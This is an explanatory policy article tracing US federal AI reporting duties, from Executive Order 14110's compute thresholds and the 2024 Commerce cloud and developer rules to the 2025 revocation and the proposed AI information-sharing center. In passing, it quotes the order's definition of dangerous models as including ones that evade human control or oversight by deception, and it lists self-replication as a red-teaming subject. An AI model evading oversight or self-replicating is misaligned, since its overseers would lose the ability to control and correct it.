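# US Federal AI Reporting Requirements, from Executive Order 14110 to the 2025 AI Action Plan

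## What the October 2023 executive order required, and on what legal power

The US federal government has used orders, proposed rules and requests to seek information from companies that develop AI models or rent out the computers that train them. These efforts began with *Executive Order 14110*, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023. It told the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and his administration turned to voluntary sharing of information about threats. By late 2026 the White House was again asking AI companies for reports, this time about incidents.

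Developers also monitor how customers use their models, and sometimes they catch a user trying to break into a network or build a weapon with a model's help. It is hard to determine whether any federal measure required developers to tell the government about such users, partly because officials and critics use the word "reporting" for quite different duties.

### Four kinds of report

A development report describes what a company is training, how it protects the model and what its tests found. The company has to report because it is building a model, even if nothing has gone wrong. A customer-identity record is kept under a know-your-customer (KYC) duty like the one banks have. The company establishes who a customer is and keeps the evidence, possibly without ever sharing it. An incident report follows a failure, such as a model that misbehaves, a break-in at the company or harm to somebody.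 A misuse report describes a user whom the developer has detected using a model, or trying to, for a malicious purpose.

If a customer asks a model for help growing a dangerous pathogen and the model refuses, only a duty to report misuse would bring that customer to an official's attention, even if the company has the customer's name on file. The refusal is not an incident, because nothing has failed, and it does not change the company's training plans.

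### The two statutes behind the order

An executive order is a written instruction from the president, mostly to federal agencies. It can direct the Commerce Department to write a rule or send out a questionnaire, but it cannot by itself bind a private company. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* explains that an executive order has the force of law only where the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president the relevant power. The 2023 order based its reporting requirements on two acts of Congress.

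One of the order's legal bases was the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. Title I of the act lets the president put defense contracts ahead of other orders and allocate scarce materials. Title III funds new production capacity through loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII contains various other powers, including section 705, which lets the president obtain information, require reports and inspect records "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Anyone who willfully refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The act is temporary, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, Congress has renewed and changed it dozens of times. The renewal in force when Biden signed the order ran until September 30, 2025.

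The order's other legal basis was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president regulate dealings with foreign persons during a declared national emergency. The emergency was declared in April 2015 over malicious cyber activity. The order used IEEPA only for sections 4.2(c) and (d), which required Commerce to propose rules on the foreign customers of American cloud providers. Because IEEPA applies only when a foreign party is involved, the requirement that American developers report on their own models rested on the Defense Production Act (DPA) alone.

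### Which models, and what their developers had to report

The duties applied to what the order called dual-use foundation models. A model qualifies under Section 3(k) only if it meets all of the following conditions. It is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting missing pieces of its training data. It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and is applicable in a wide range of contexts. It also performs very well, or "could be easily modified" to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health and safety.

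The definition gives three examples of such a danger:

- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks through automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws;
- evading human control or oversight by deception or obfuscation.

Safeguards made no difference to the definition. A model that refused every dangerous request still counted if the capability lay underneath.

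Section 4.2(a) gave Commerce 90 days to start requiring companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" such models to provide information on an ongoing basis. A company could therefore have to report before it had trained anything.

Companies had to describe any current or planned training, together with the physical and digital protections that kept sophisticated attackers from tampering with it. They had to state who owned and who possessed the weights of each model, and how they protected them. (The weights are the parameters as they stand after training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.)

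The companies also had to report the results of red-teaming, structured tests in which people attack a system to find its flaws. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. They also had to describe what they had done in response to the results. Section 4.2(a) did not require companies to run any tests, so a developer that had never tested its model for biological risk had no results to report on that subject.

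The last item required any company, individual or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. This would have applied even to a firm that built data centers but never trained a model.

### The thresholds and their arithmetic

Outsiders cannot tell whether a model "could be easily modified" to do something dangerous, so the order needed a measurable trigger. Section 4.2(b) left the Commerce Department to define one, and set interim thresholds that applied until it did. A model was covered if its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeded 10^26. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. A computing cluster was covered if its machines were in a single data center, had network links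 of over 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

The cluster test and the general model test fit together. A cluster at the threshold reaches 10^26 operations in

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds,

or about 11.6 days. Real training runs never keep every chip busy, and at 40% of full speed the same run takes 29 days. The order was in effect asking for the location of every machine that could produce a reportable model in about a month.

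| Training run | Operations | At full speed | At 40% use |
|---|---|---|---|
| General threshold | 10^26 | 11.6 days | 29 days |
| GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 52 minutes | 2 hours 11 minutes |
| Biological threshold | 10^23 | 17 minutes | 42 minutes |

Morrison Foerster estimated that a cluster would need around 50,000 of Nvidia's H100, then the leading AI chip, to reach the threshold of 10^20 operations a second. The firm divided the threshold by the 1,979 trillion operations a second listed in Nvidia's data sheet. That speed assumes sparsity, which lets the chip skip some calculations involving zeros. Without sparsity, an H100 runs at half the speed, and the cluster would need about 100,000. The order did not specify which speed to use, so it was unclear which count applied. In September 2024, Commerce drafted a permanent rule that specified speed "without sparsity".

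Few companies were near these thresholds in 2023. GPT-3 had used about 318 times less computation than the general threshold. An attendee told *Time* that, at the briefing on the order, a Biden administration official had said the threshold would exclude current models and probably cover the next generation. The law firm also expected some companies to build just under the limits, as Nvidia had done with its chips after the US restricted exports. The cluster test made that fairly easy. A cluster half the threshold size could still perform 10^26 operations in 58 days at 40% use, and its owner would not have had to report it, though the finished model would still have been subject to reporting.

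The interim thresholds in section 4.2(b) did not fully match the definition in section 3(k), because they did not mention dual-use foundation models. Morrison Foerster assumed that any model over a threshold must be one. That is reasonable for a large general model, but a model trained mainly on DNA or protein sequences may have far fewer than the tens of billions of parameters the definition requires, and may be useful for only one kind of work. Section 4.2(b) seems to make the threshold alone decisive, but a developer of biological models had some room to argue that its model was not covered.

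### The survey of January 2024

Commerce assigned the work to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls. On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. BIS confirmed the date that September in its notice proposing the permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024).

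Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said on the day the survey went out that companies would have to share information "every time they train a new large language model", but the order covered only models above the thresholds. On January 29, the White House fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024) announced that the government had used the DPA to compel reports on the most powerful models and on large clusters. Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, reported that Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public".

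There is no record of which companies reported. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) predicted that the order would affect OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. A year after the order, the Department of Commerce stated that companies had notified it of their red-team results and their plans to train powerful models. This is hard to interpret, because BIS estimated in its September 2024 notice that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and added that the general threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". The test results presumably concerned models below the threshold or models not yet released, but Commerce did not specify which.

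*Transparency of AI EO Implementation*, an audit by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, found in February 2024 that Commerce had not disclosed its dealings with companies or what they had provided. It rated the duty "in progress" based on public statements and press reports. The BIS notice gives the survey's date and describes the recipients in general terms, but does not include their number or names, the questions, or the findings.

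Section 705(d) of the statute explains some of this secrecy. It forbids officials to publish information that a company supplied in confidence, unless the president finds that withholding it would harm the national defense. This protects companies' answers, but it would not have prevented Commerce from publishing a blank questionnaire or the number of companies that received one.

### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

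Republican politicians, libertarian commentators and some technology lobby groups argued almost from the start that the DPA did not authorize these requirements. At a budget hearing in June 2024, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told Raimondo that Congress had meant the act for wartime munitions and that AI developers had nothing to do with the defense supply chain. Raimondo answered that defense now depends on AI, semiconductors, data centers, satellites and drones as well as tanks and missiles. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group, objected in its account of the exchange, *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), that the act exists to remedy production shortfalls and that there was no shortfall of AI. In a statement in a House hearing record, a lawmaker complained that the order was using emergency powers to make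 developers hand over proprietary data.

Mehra (2025) made the most developed version of the case in *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University. Mehra conceded that section 705 of the DPA is broadly worded, but the president may use it only as "necessary or appropriate" to enforce or administer the act. The act's purpose is to secure critical goods for the national defense, which it defines to include military and energy production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Past presidents had used the DPA for tangible needs, from minerals in the 1950s to ventilators in 2020, whereas AI was in plentiful supply and the order cited bias, fraud and lost jobs. Mehra thought a court might apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find powers of great economic or political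 significance in vague statutory language.

In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) considered the main objections legally dubious. They noted that section 705 does not require a national emergency and that BIS has long used it to survey defense-related industries. BIS completed a study of information technology supply chains in 2022. Its 2018 survey of suppliers for the C-17 military transport plane included more than ten pages on what those firms paid for physical and digital security. Commerce had already assessed the American AI sector in 1994. Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, likewise presented the proposed rule as an extension of the bureau's "long history" of such surveys (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024).

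The argument from production looks weak against the text of section 705. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that the power includes "industry studies assessing the capabilities of the United States industrial base". The government does not need a shortage to begin such a study, and the study may well find none. BIS based its justification in the Federal Register on the 2003 sentence. It argued that makers of aircraft, surveillance equipment and security software were already using AI, so the government had to know which models existed, whether they were reliable, how well their developers protected them and what an enemy might do with them.

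Mehra's point about purposes is also weaker than it first seems, because the passages on bias, fraud and employment come from the opening sections, which introduce an order that covered subjects from immigration to health care. Section 4.2(a) has its own purpose, "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense and critical infrastructure. Mehra also accepted that a president could probably make AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities if the order tied the demand to specific foreign threats. Both sides therefore thought section 705 could apply to AI developers, but they disagreed about how close the link to defense had to be.

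Defenders found the open-ended schedule harder to justify. Bullock and colleagues themselves called it unusual, because earlier surveys had covered an industry at a single point in time. They also recalled that President George H. W. Bush, when he signed the 1992 renewal of the act, had warned that collecting such data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" in business. The 2003 amendment largely undercuts Bush's warning, but it does not settle whether a permanent reporting system is still a "study".

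Officials' descriptions of the order also differed from its text. If the aim was to check that models were safe before their public release, as Buchanan suggested, critics had some reason to see the reporting requirement as a form of regulation. But section 4.2(a) gave Commerce no power to delay or forbid a release, so a company with alarming test results could still release its model after reporting them. On the text alone, the demand for information was probably lawful, though a court would have had most reason to hesitate over its indefinite duration. Nobody had sued by July 2024, and the order's revocation six months later removed the reason to do so.

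### Whether any clause reached misuse by users

The reports listed in section 4.2(a) covered a company's own AI development: what it planned to train, who held the weights, how it protected them, what its testers found and what hardware it owned. The list did not include a duty to report incidents. A theft of weights would arguably have changed a company's answer about who possessed them, but the order did not mention breaches or set a deadline for disclosing a theft.

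The order's definition of red-teaming covers "potential risks associated with the misuse of the system", so a developer's report might have described how an attacker could misuse a model. The attackers in such a test, though, are the developer's own staff or contractors. Section 4.2(c), on cloud providers, came closer to covering actual misuse, because it concerned customers and mentioned malicious cyber activity. But its reporting requirement would have applied when a foreign customer trained a sufficiently large model, whether or not the provider suspected misuse.

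Section 4.4(b) came closest to requiring misuse reports, but it concerned companies that make synthetic DNA to order rather than AI developers. It directed the White House science office to draw up a framework that would encourage these companies to screen their orders and would include "processes for the reporting of concerning activity to enforcement entities". The framework's strongest requirement was that researchers with federal life-science funding buy from suppliers that followed it. Section 5.2(d) had the Department of Homeland Security assign staff to collect and analyze reports of AI-related intellectual property theft, but did not require anyone to submit one.

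In 2024, section 4.2(a) therefore required a developer over the threshold to tell Commerce if its own testers had got its model to produce instructions for a biological weapon, but not if a customer later did the same.

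## The two rules Commerce proposed in 2024

Commerce's January 2024 survey collected only one set of answers. To get reports regularly, Commerce had to write regulations, and it proposed two that year. The cloud rule, proposed on January 29, would have required companies that rent out computers to identify their foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models. The developer rule, proposed on September 11, would have required AI developers and owners of large computing clusters to report every quarter. Both were opened to public comment, and neither was in force when President Biden left office in January 2025.

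### Where the cloud rule came from

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined instructions from two executive orders. President Trump signed the older one, Executive Order 13984, on January 19, 2021. It addressed foreign hackers who rent American servers, use them to steal data or attack infrastructure, and move to new ones before investigators arrive with a legal demand. Foreign resellers of American computing power made these hackers harder to trace because they might not record their customers' identities. The order directed Commerce to propose rules for verifying the identity of foreign customers.

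Section 4.2(c) of the 2023 order added an AI reporting requirement. Cloud providers had to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential uses in cyberattacks, and had to cut off foreign resellers that would not supply the same reports. Section 4.2(d) required American providers to ensure that their foreign resellers checked customers' identities.

The rule applied to infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers, companies that rent out computing power, storage or networking on which customers run their own software. The definition included free trials, proxy services and content delivery networks. BSA (2024), a software industry association, read it as excluding services whose customers only use the provider's own software. On that reading, the rule did not cover a company that only offered a chatbot. It did cover Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but because they rent out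 servers, not because they develop models.

### What providers had to do about foreign customers

Each provider had to write a customer identification program suited to its size and risks. The program had to establish whether a customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. (A beneficial owner is someone who has substantial control of the customer or owns at least 25% of it.) If they all were, the rest of the rule did not apply to that account.

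Under the proposal, the provider had to collect foreign customers' and owners' names, addresses, means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers, and the IP addresses they used to access the account, with the time of each access. It had to verify identities before opening an account, using documents or some other method, and keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used. Commerce left out national identity numbers because it thought checking them would be too burdensome.

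Providers also had to make sure their foreign resellers ran equivalent programs. If a provider received evidence that a reseller had no working program, or was not making a good-faith effort to prevent malicious use, the provider had to take steps to close the reseller's account. It also had to report any malicious cyber activity it discovered to the "relevant authorities", and end the relationship within 30 days if the reseller did not fix the problem.

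This was the closest either proposal came to requiring misuse reports, and it was narrow. It was triggered by a reseller's failure, set no deadline for telling the authorities, and left the provider to describe its own reporting procedure. It also applied to companies that rent out servers rather than to AI developers as such. The proposed text did not require providers to submit "red flags" (signs of possible malicious cyber activity) to Commerce or another agency, though BIS asked the public whether it should.

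Every year the provider had to certify to Commerce that its program met the rule. The certification covered its methods for verifying customers and for detecting malicious activity and large training runs, the number of its customers, a list of its foreign resellers, and the accounts whose holders it could not verify. Commerce could require the provider to submit its written program within ten days and could request an audit.

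A provider could avoid the identity checks by running an approved abuse-deterrence program to detect and respond to suspicious behavior. Permitted responses included notifying law enforcement, closing an account, and deciding that no action was needed. Commerce would consider whether the provider cooperated voluntarily with investigators, and it could revoke the exemption at any time. Exempt providers would still have to report AI training.

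Finally, the rule would let Commerce prohibit or restrict accounts held by particular foreign persons, or by customers in particular countries, if it found reasonable grounds to believe they were using American cloud services for malicious cyber activity. Commerce would first have to consult other departments and weigh the harm to legitimate business. A restriction would last up to 365 days unless Commerce extended it.

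### The report on foreign AI training

A provider would have had to file a training report when it had "knowledge" of a transaction by or for a foreign person that led, or could lead, to training a large AI model that might help someone carry out cyberattacks. The relevant capabilities included finding software vulnerabilities, deceiving people into giving up access, and spreading disinformation. Commerce was to publish the technical conditions for such a model later, which might include a threshold for training compute.

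"Knowledge" had the same meaning as in the export control rules. It covered both certainty and awareness of a high probability. Officials could infer that awareness from a company's conscious disregard or willful avoidance of the facts, so a provider could not protect itself by declining to read a customer's contract.

The report would have had to identify the customer and give its payment details and access records. It would also have had to estimate the number of operations in the training run, give the start and end dates, name the main type of chip, and describe how the customer protected the model's weights. Finally, it would have had to cover any security breaches and insider threats over the previous four years that had exposed weights or source code. Commerce would have learned about some past incidents this way, but only as part of a report on new training.

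Violating any part of the rule carried a civil penalty of up to $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Willful violations carried a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

Suppose that on June 3 a Brazilian company signs a contract with a Singapore reseller that rents its computing capacity from an American provider. The reseller knows from the contract that the company will train a model that meets Commerce's technical conditions.

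| Who acts | What it must do | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller | Verify the company and its beneficial owners | Kept on file | Before opening the account |
| Reseller | Report the company's identity and the training run | American provider | June 18 |
| American provider | Pass on the reseller's report | Commerce | July 3 |
| American provider | Answer any follow-up questions | Commerce | 15 days after the request |

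If the American provider also knew about the run on June 3, its report would be due on June 18. If the reseller found out late, it would have 15 days from its discovery, but the provider's 30 days would run from the transaction and might already have expired. If the reseller refused to report, the provider would have to demand proof of compliance and then suspend service to the reseller.

The report would be due even if nobody in this chain suspected the Brazilian company of anything. Commerce would learn only that a foreign company was training a model with the potential for malicious use. If the company had instead rented the servers to write malware with an existing model, no training report would have been due, because it would not have been training a model.

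### Objections to the cloud rule

BIS received nearly 500 comments, Friedman reported in *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers*. Industry groups generally accepted the aim of stopping foreign hackers but doubted that identity checks would achieve it. In a letter published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), eleven associations argued that attackers would not give their real details. Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, added that state-backed hackers use stolen credentials to pass as Americans. In *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024), the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, expected them to sign up through American front men. All three preferred abuse-deterrence programs, in which providers judge an account by its behavior.

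BIS had heard the same objection in 2021, when it first asked for comments on the Trump order. It kept the checks but let providers adapt them to their own risks, and it offered the exemption. Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supported customer identification as an important step "despite its limitations".

The objection is weaker against the training report. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 70 million hours of H100 chip time at 40% use. An order that large would be hard to hide, even if the customer might conceal its owners behind a shell company.

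BIS estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms and cost them between about $271,000 and $171.7 million a year. The upper figure included every telecommunications reseller in the country, most of which probably did not sell cloud services. BSA pointed out that a provider would have to examine all its customers to learn which were foreign, and Voci thought small firms would need entire compliance teams. Microsoft called the data collection requirements "burdensome and ineffective" (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*). BIS declined to exempt small providers, because attackers could use them to reach larger networks, but it allowed domestic resellers to adopt their suppliers' programs.

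Privacy groups worried about the records providers would have to keep. The Center for Democracy & Technology, CDT (2024), expected that Americans would have to show passports to prove their status and that providers would keep copies in case of an audit. The rule defined a US person more broadly than CDT did, including anyone located in the country, but providers would have found location hard to verify too. CDT also warned that two years of stored payment and access data would attract the hackers the rule was meant to stop. BSA proposed keeping records for 90 days instead. BIS had chosen two years so that investigators could still obtain the records after they began to suspect an account, and it required providers to secure them. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) also raised the concern that collecting the data could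 harm civil society groups and marginalized people abroad.

American companies also feared losing foreign customers. Amazon Web Services told Commerce that the rule could drive these customers to foreign providers, Friedman (2024) reported in *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*. The US-China Business Council's *USCBC Comments on Bureau of Industry and Security* said Huawei and Alibaba would likely benefit, especially in emerging markets. Voci suggested limiting both the identity checks and the training reports to customers from countries of concern. That would have reassured allies, but a buyer from a country of concern could then have tried ordering through a subsidiary elsewhere.

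### The conflict with the Stored Communications Act

The most serious legal objection applied only to the training report, which commenters said conflicted with the Stored Communications Act of 1986. With narrow exceptions, the Act bars companies that store or process data for the public from giving customer records to the government without legal process. Officials need at least a subpoena for names and payment details, a court order for most other records, and a warrant for the content of communications. CDT, BSA, the Chamber, the eleven associations, the US-China Business Council and the Global Network Initiative all raised this objection.

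CDT argued that IEEPA's general powers could not override such a specific statute. The national emergency over cyberattacks did not meet the 1986 act's emergency exception, which requires an imminent risk of death or serious injury. As the Global Network Initiative noted, the proposal did not explain how the two laws interacted. Commerce would have needed to resolve this before making the report mandatory. CDT pointed out that the government could already use subpoenas in criminal investigations and national security letters in terrorism and espionage cases. Those tools are useful once investigators have a case, but Commerce was supposed to receive the training report before anyone had a suspect.

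Providers also said they could not supply much of the information. They generally cannot see what customers run on their machines, and their contracts often forbid them to look. Voci thought a provider could normally see only how much computing power a customer used, on what chips and over what period. BSA suggested that foreign customers report directly to the US government, leaving the provider to check only that they had done so. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) asked Commerce to let providers rely on customers' own certifications. This would have eased the conflict with the 1986 act, but it was hard to reconcile with the joint letter the coalition had also signed, which rejected identity checks because malicious customers lie.

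### Disagreement over which models to report

Without published technical conditions, nobody could say which models the cloud rule covered. CDT thought the definition might include almost any large model, since any model that writes fluent text can help spread disinformation. NetChoice, a technology trade association, warned that the requirement could severely constrain AI development, which depends on rapid testing of new designs (NetChoice, 2024).

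BSA and the Chamber both asked for a threshold of 10^26 operations. BSA admitted that this was an imperfect measure of danger, because it would cover customers who used a lot of computing power for other purposes and miss small but powerful models. BSA still preferred it to a judgment about what a model might be able to do, because a provider can at least measure computing power.

Supporters of oversight disagreed about how far to go. Before the 2023 order, Egan and Heim had proposed know-your-customer rules for computing power in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) and argued that this could reveal emerging risks earlier. Feldgoise and Dohmen wanted BIS to go ahead with customer identification alone, and in CSET's *Comment on BIS Request for Comment* they asked it to state more clearly which risks the AI monitoring was meant to address.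 The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on the Commerce Department's Proposed Cloud Computing Rules* urged Commerce to broaden the rule to cover models that could help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This was a fair point, because the cloud rule defined the danger only in terms of cyberattacks.

### The developer rule and its quarterly notices

BIS published the proposed developer rule in the Federal Register on September 11, 2024, and took comments until October 11. The proposal was meant to implement section 4.2(a) of the executive order and relied on the Defense Production Act, whose scope critics were already disputing. It covered American companies, universities and individuals, and anyone else located in the United States.

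Notices were due on the 15th of January, April, July and October. A developer had to send one by email if it had carried out a training run above the threshold or acquired a large enough cluster during the quarter, or planned to do either in the next six months. A notice due on April 15, for example, had to include everything planned until October 15. BIS would then send detailed questions, which the developer had to answer within 30 days. The developer had 14 days to supply information missing from an answer and seven days to clarify one. A developer with nothing new to report still had to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop.

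The proposed thresholds differed from the order's interim ones in several ways.

| | Order's interim threshold | BIS proposal |
|---|---|---|
| General models | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | Over 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster's network speed | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Cluster's computing speed | 10^20 operations a second, sparsity not addressed | Over 10^20 operations a second, without sparsity |
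| Cluster's location | A single data center | No such limit |

The faster network requirement and the exclusion of sparsity would have exempted some clusters. Dropping the single-site condition would have covered others, since an owner could no longer have avoided reporting by splitting a tightly connected cluster between two buildings. BIS also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations, so that companies would not arrive at different totals for the same run.

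BIS expected the developer rule to cover no more than 15 companies and take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or 83 a quarter. For the cloud rule, it had estimated more than 245,000 hours just to learn the requirements and set up the identification programs. The developer rule would have taken much less time because it required a few large companies to report on their own work, whereas the cloud rule required providers to investigate their customers.

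Confidentiality was a harder problem because a government database of model developers' security measures and test results would have been an obvious target for hackers. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. The agency promised to protect it under section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act, which restricts publication but does not by itself prevent hacking.

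BIS also invited comments on the reporting schedule and thresholds. The weakness BSA had acknowledged in the compute threshold applied here too, because a developer could build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations and never have to send a notice. BIS planned to update the thresholds as the technology changed, but computing power would remain an indirect measure of danger.

The detailed questions had to cover the order's main subjects. The proposal added "other information" about safety and reliability, or about activities and risks that raised national security concerns. The Federal Register notice cited section 4.2(a) as the source of this item, although the order's list does not include it. The item would have allowed BIS to ask a developer whether customers had tried to misuse its model, but the developer would not have had to report such attempts unless asked. For example,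 a company that caught a hacker using its model in late April could have left the case out of its July notice, which had to cover only training runs and clusters.

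## The 2025 revocation and the Action Plan's voluntary sharing center

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. That ended Commerce's instruction to collect reports from AI developers, but it didn't affect the order Trump signed in 2021, which part of the cloud rule was based on. Six months later, the administration's AI Action Plan proposed an alternative, a center where companies could voluntarily share information about threats.

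### The two orders of January 2025

Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), revoked a list of 78 of President Biden's orders and memoranda. Executive Order 14110, on AI, is number 59, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination and one on sanctions over violence in the West Bank. The opening section contains complaints about diversity programs, open borders, climate policy and inflation, but does not mention AI.

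Three days later, the White House's Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave a reason specific to AI, describing existing policies as "barriers to American AI innovation". It told three presidential advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order. Agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind any action that stood in the way of American "AI dominance", or propose doing so, and grant whatever exemptions they could in the meantime. The advisers also had 180 days to write an action plan.

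Neither order discussed the reporting requirements. The Action Plan later said that the 2023 order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", which suggests that the administration objected mainly to what might have followed. In December 2025, in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump described the 2023 order as an "attempt to paralyze this industry". That description is hard to reconcile with BIS's expectation that its developer rule would cover a handful of companies.

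### What became of each measure

The duty to report under the Defense Production Act ended with the order, because section 4.2(a) had been an instruction to Commerce. The statute was unaffected, so a later order could have directed Commerce to use section 705 again, provided Congress kept that section in force. Neither January order specified what Commerce should do with the answers it had already received.

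The developer rule had been proposed in the Federal Register but not finalized when the revocation removed the instruction it was meant to carry out. A proposed rule does not lapse automatically when that happens. The agency can formally withdraw it or stop working on it.

Commerce's semiannual regulatory agenda offers some evidence of which course BIS took. *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary of a recent edition, lists pending, completed and withdrawn rules, and neither 2024 proposal is among them. The firm selected rules affecting international trade, so it might have passed over the developer rule, but the cloud rule concerned foreign customers and would have been an odd omission. BIS has probably let both proposals lie dormant, though the firm's selection is weak evidence for that.

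The cloud rule kept part of its legal basis. According to the Department of Commerce's summary (2024), the identity checks came from Executive Order 13984, which Trump issued in January 2021. That order is not on the January 2025 list of revocations, and the national emergency on which it depends continues. The March 2025 Federal Register notice extending the emergency and the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026) both list the 2021 order among the steps taken to address the emergency, and both record Executive Order 14110 as revoked.

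BIS could therefore still finalize the identity checks under the 2021 order, but the order that called for the report on foreign AI training has been revoked. The 2021 order only directed Commerce to propose regulations, however, which it did in January 2024. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still described the rule as proposed and not enacted in a version based on a March 2025 copy.

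### What the Action Plan proposed

The administration published its plan, a set of recommendations to federal agencies, on July 23, 2025 (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). On threat information, it mainly proposed that the Department of Homeland Security set up and run an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director would help, as would Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), known until June 2025 as the US AI Safety Institute. The center would share information about threats to AI security among critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy, banking and health care.

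Homeland Security was also to publish guidance for companies on fixing AI-specific vulnerabilities and responding to AI-specific threats, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from. Federal agencies were to share the AI vulnerabilities they knew of with companies "as appropriate", through the existing channels for software flaws. Under that proposal, information would flow from the government to companies, the opposite direction from the 2023 order.

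The plan also included proposals for dealing with failures. NIST and CAISI were to work with industry so that the standards and equipment of incident response teams took account of AI. Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was to revise the playbooks that federal agencies follow after a breach and require the agencies' security chiefs to consult their chief AI officers. This requirement applied to officials, whereas for companies the plan proposed encouraging "responsible sharing".

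The plan's passage on biosecurity suggested that companies making synthetic DNA share data with one another to screen for malicious customers. This was the closest the plan came to calling for misuse reports. Neither the plan nor the 2023 order included a similar provision for AI developers.

### How a sharing center works

Information sharing and analysis centers date from 1998, when a directive from President Bill Clinton encouraged the industries that run critical infrastructure to set them up. Most are nonprofits run by their members, and most serve a single sector. Members typically pay dues and agree to keep what they receive confidential.

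A member that is attacked can submit the network addresses the attack came from, a sample of the malware, or the text of a fraudulent email. The center's analysts check the material, remove the victim's name if asked, mark how widely recipients may share it, and send it out. In return, the member receives warnings from other members, often along with the analysts' reports and government briefings.

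Companies take part because an attacker who has tried one bank will probably try another. Warning others takes the first bank little effort and may help the second a great deal, and the second may be the one giving the warning next month. Companies also feel safer reporting to a center run by peers than to a regulator. But a member can collect everyone else's warnings and contribute nothing.

The same logic could apply to AI developers. Suppose one developer closes the accounts of a group that has been using its model to write fraudulent emails, and the group opens new accounts with a competitor. If the first developer has shared the group's email domains and typical requests, the competitor can look for them instead of having to discover the group for itself.

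Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, expected AI companies to use the AI-ISAC to exchange information about threats and brief the government on what they found. It would be the first such center organized around a technology instead of a sector, so it is less obvious who would join. The Action Plan describes a service for infrastructure owners, who mostly use AI rather than build it. A center made up of hospitals and power companies would learn about attacks on their systems, but not necessarily what developers learn from watching their own users.

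### The law that protects companies when they share

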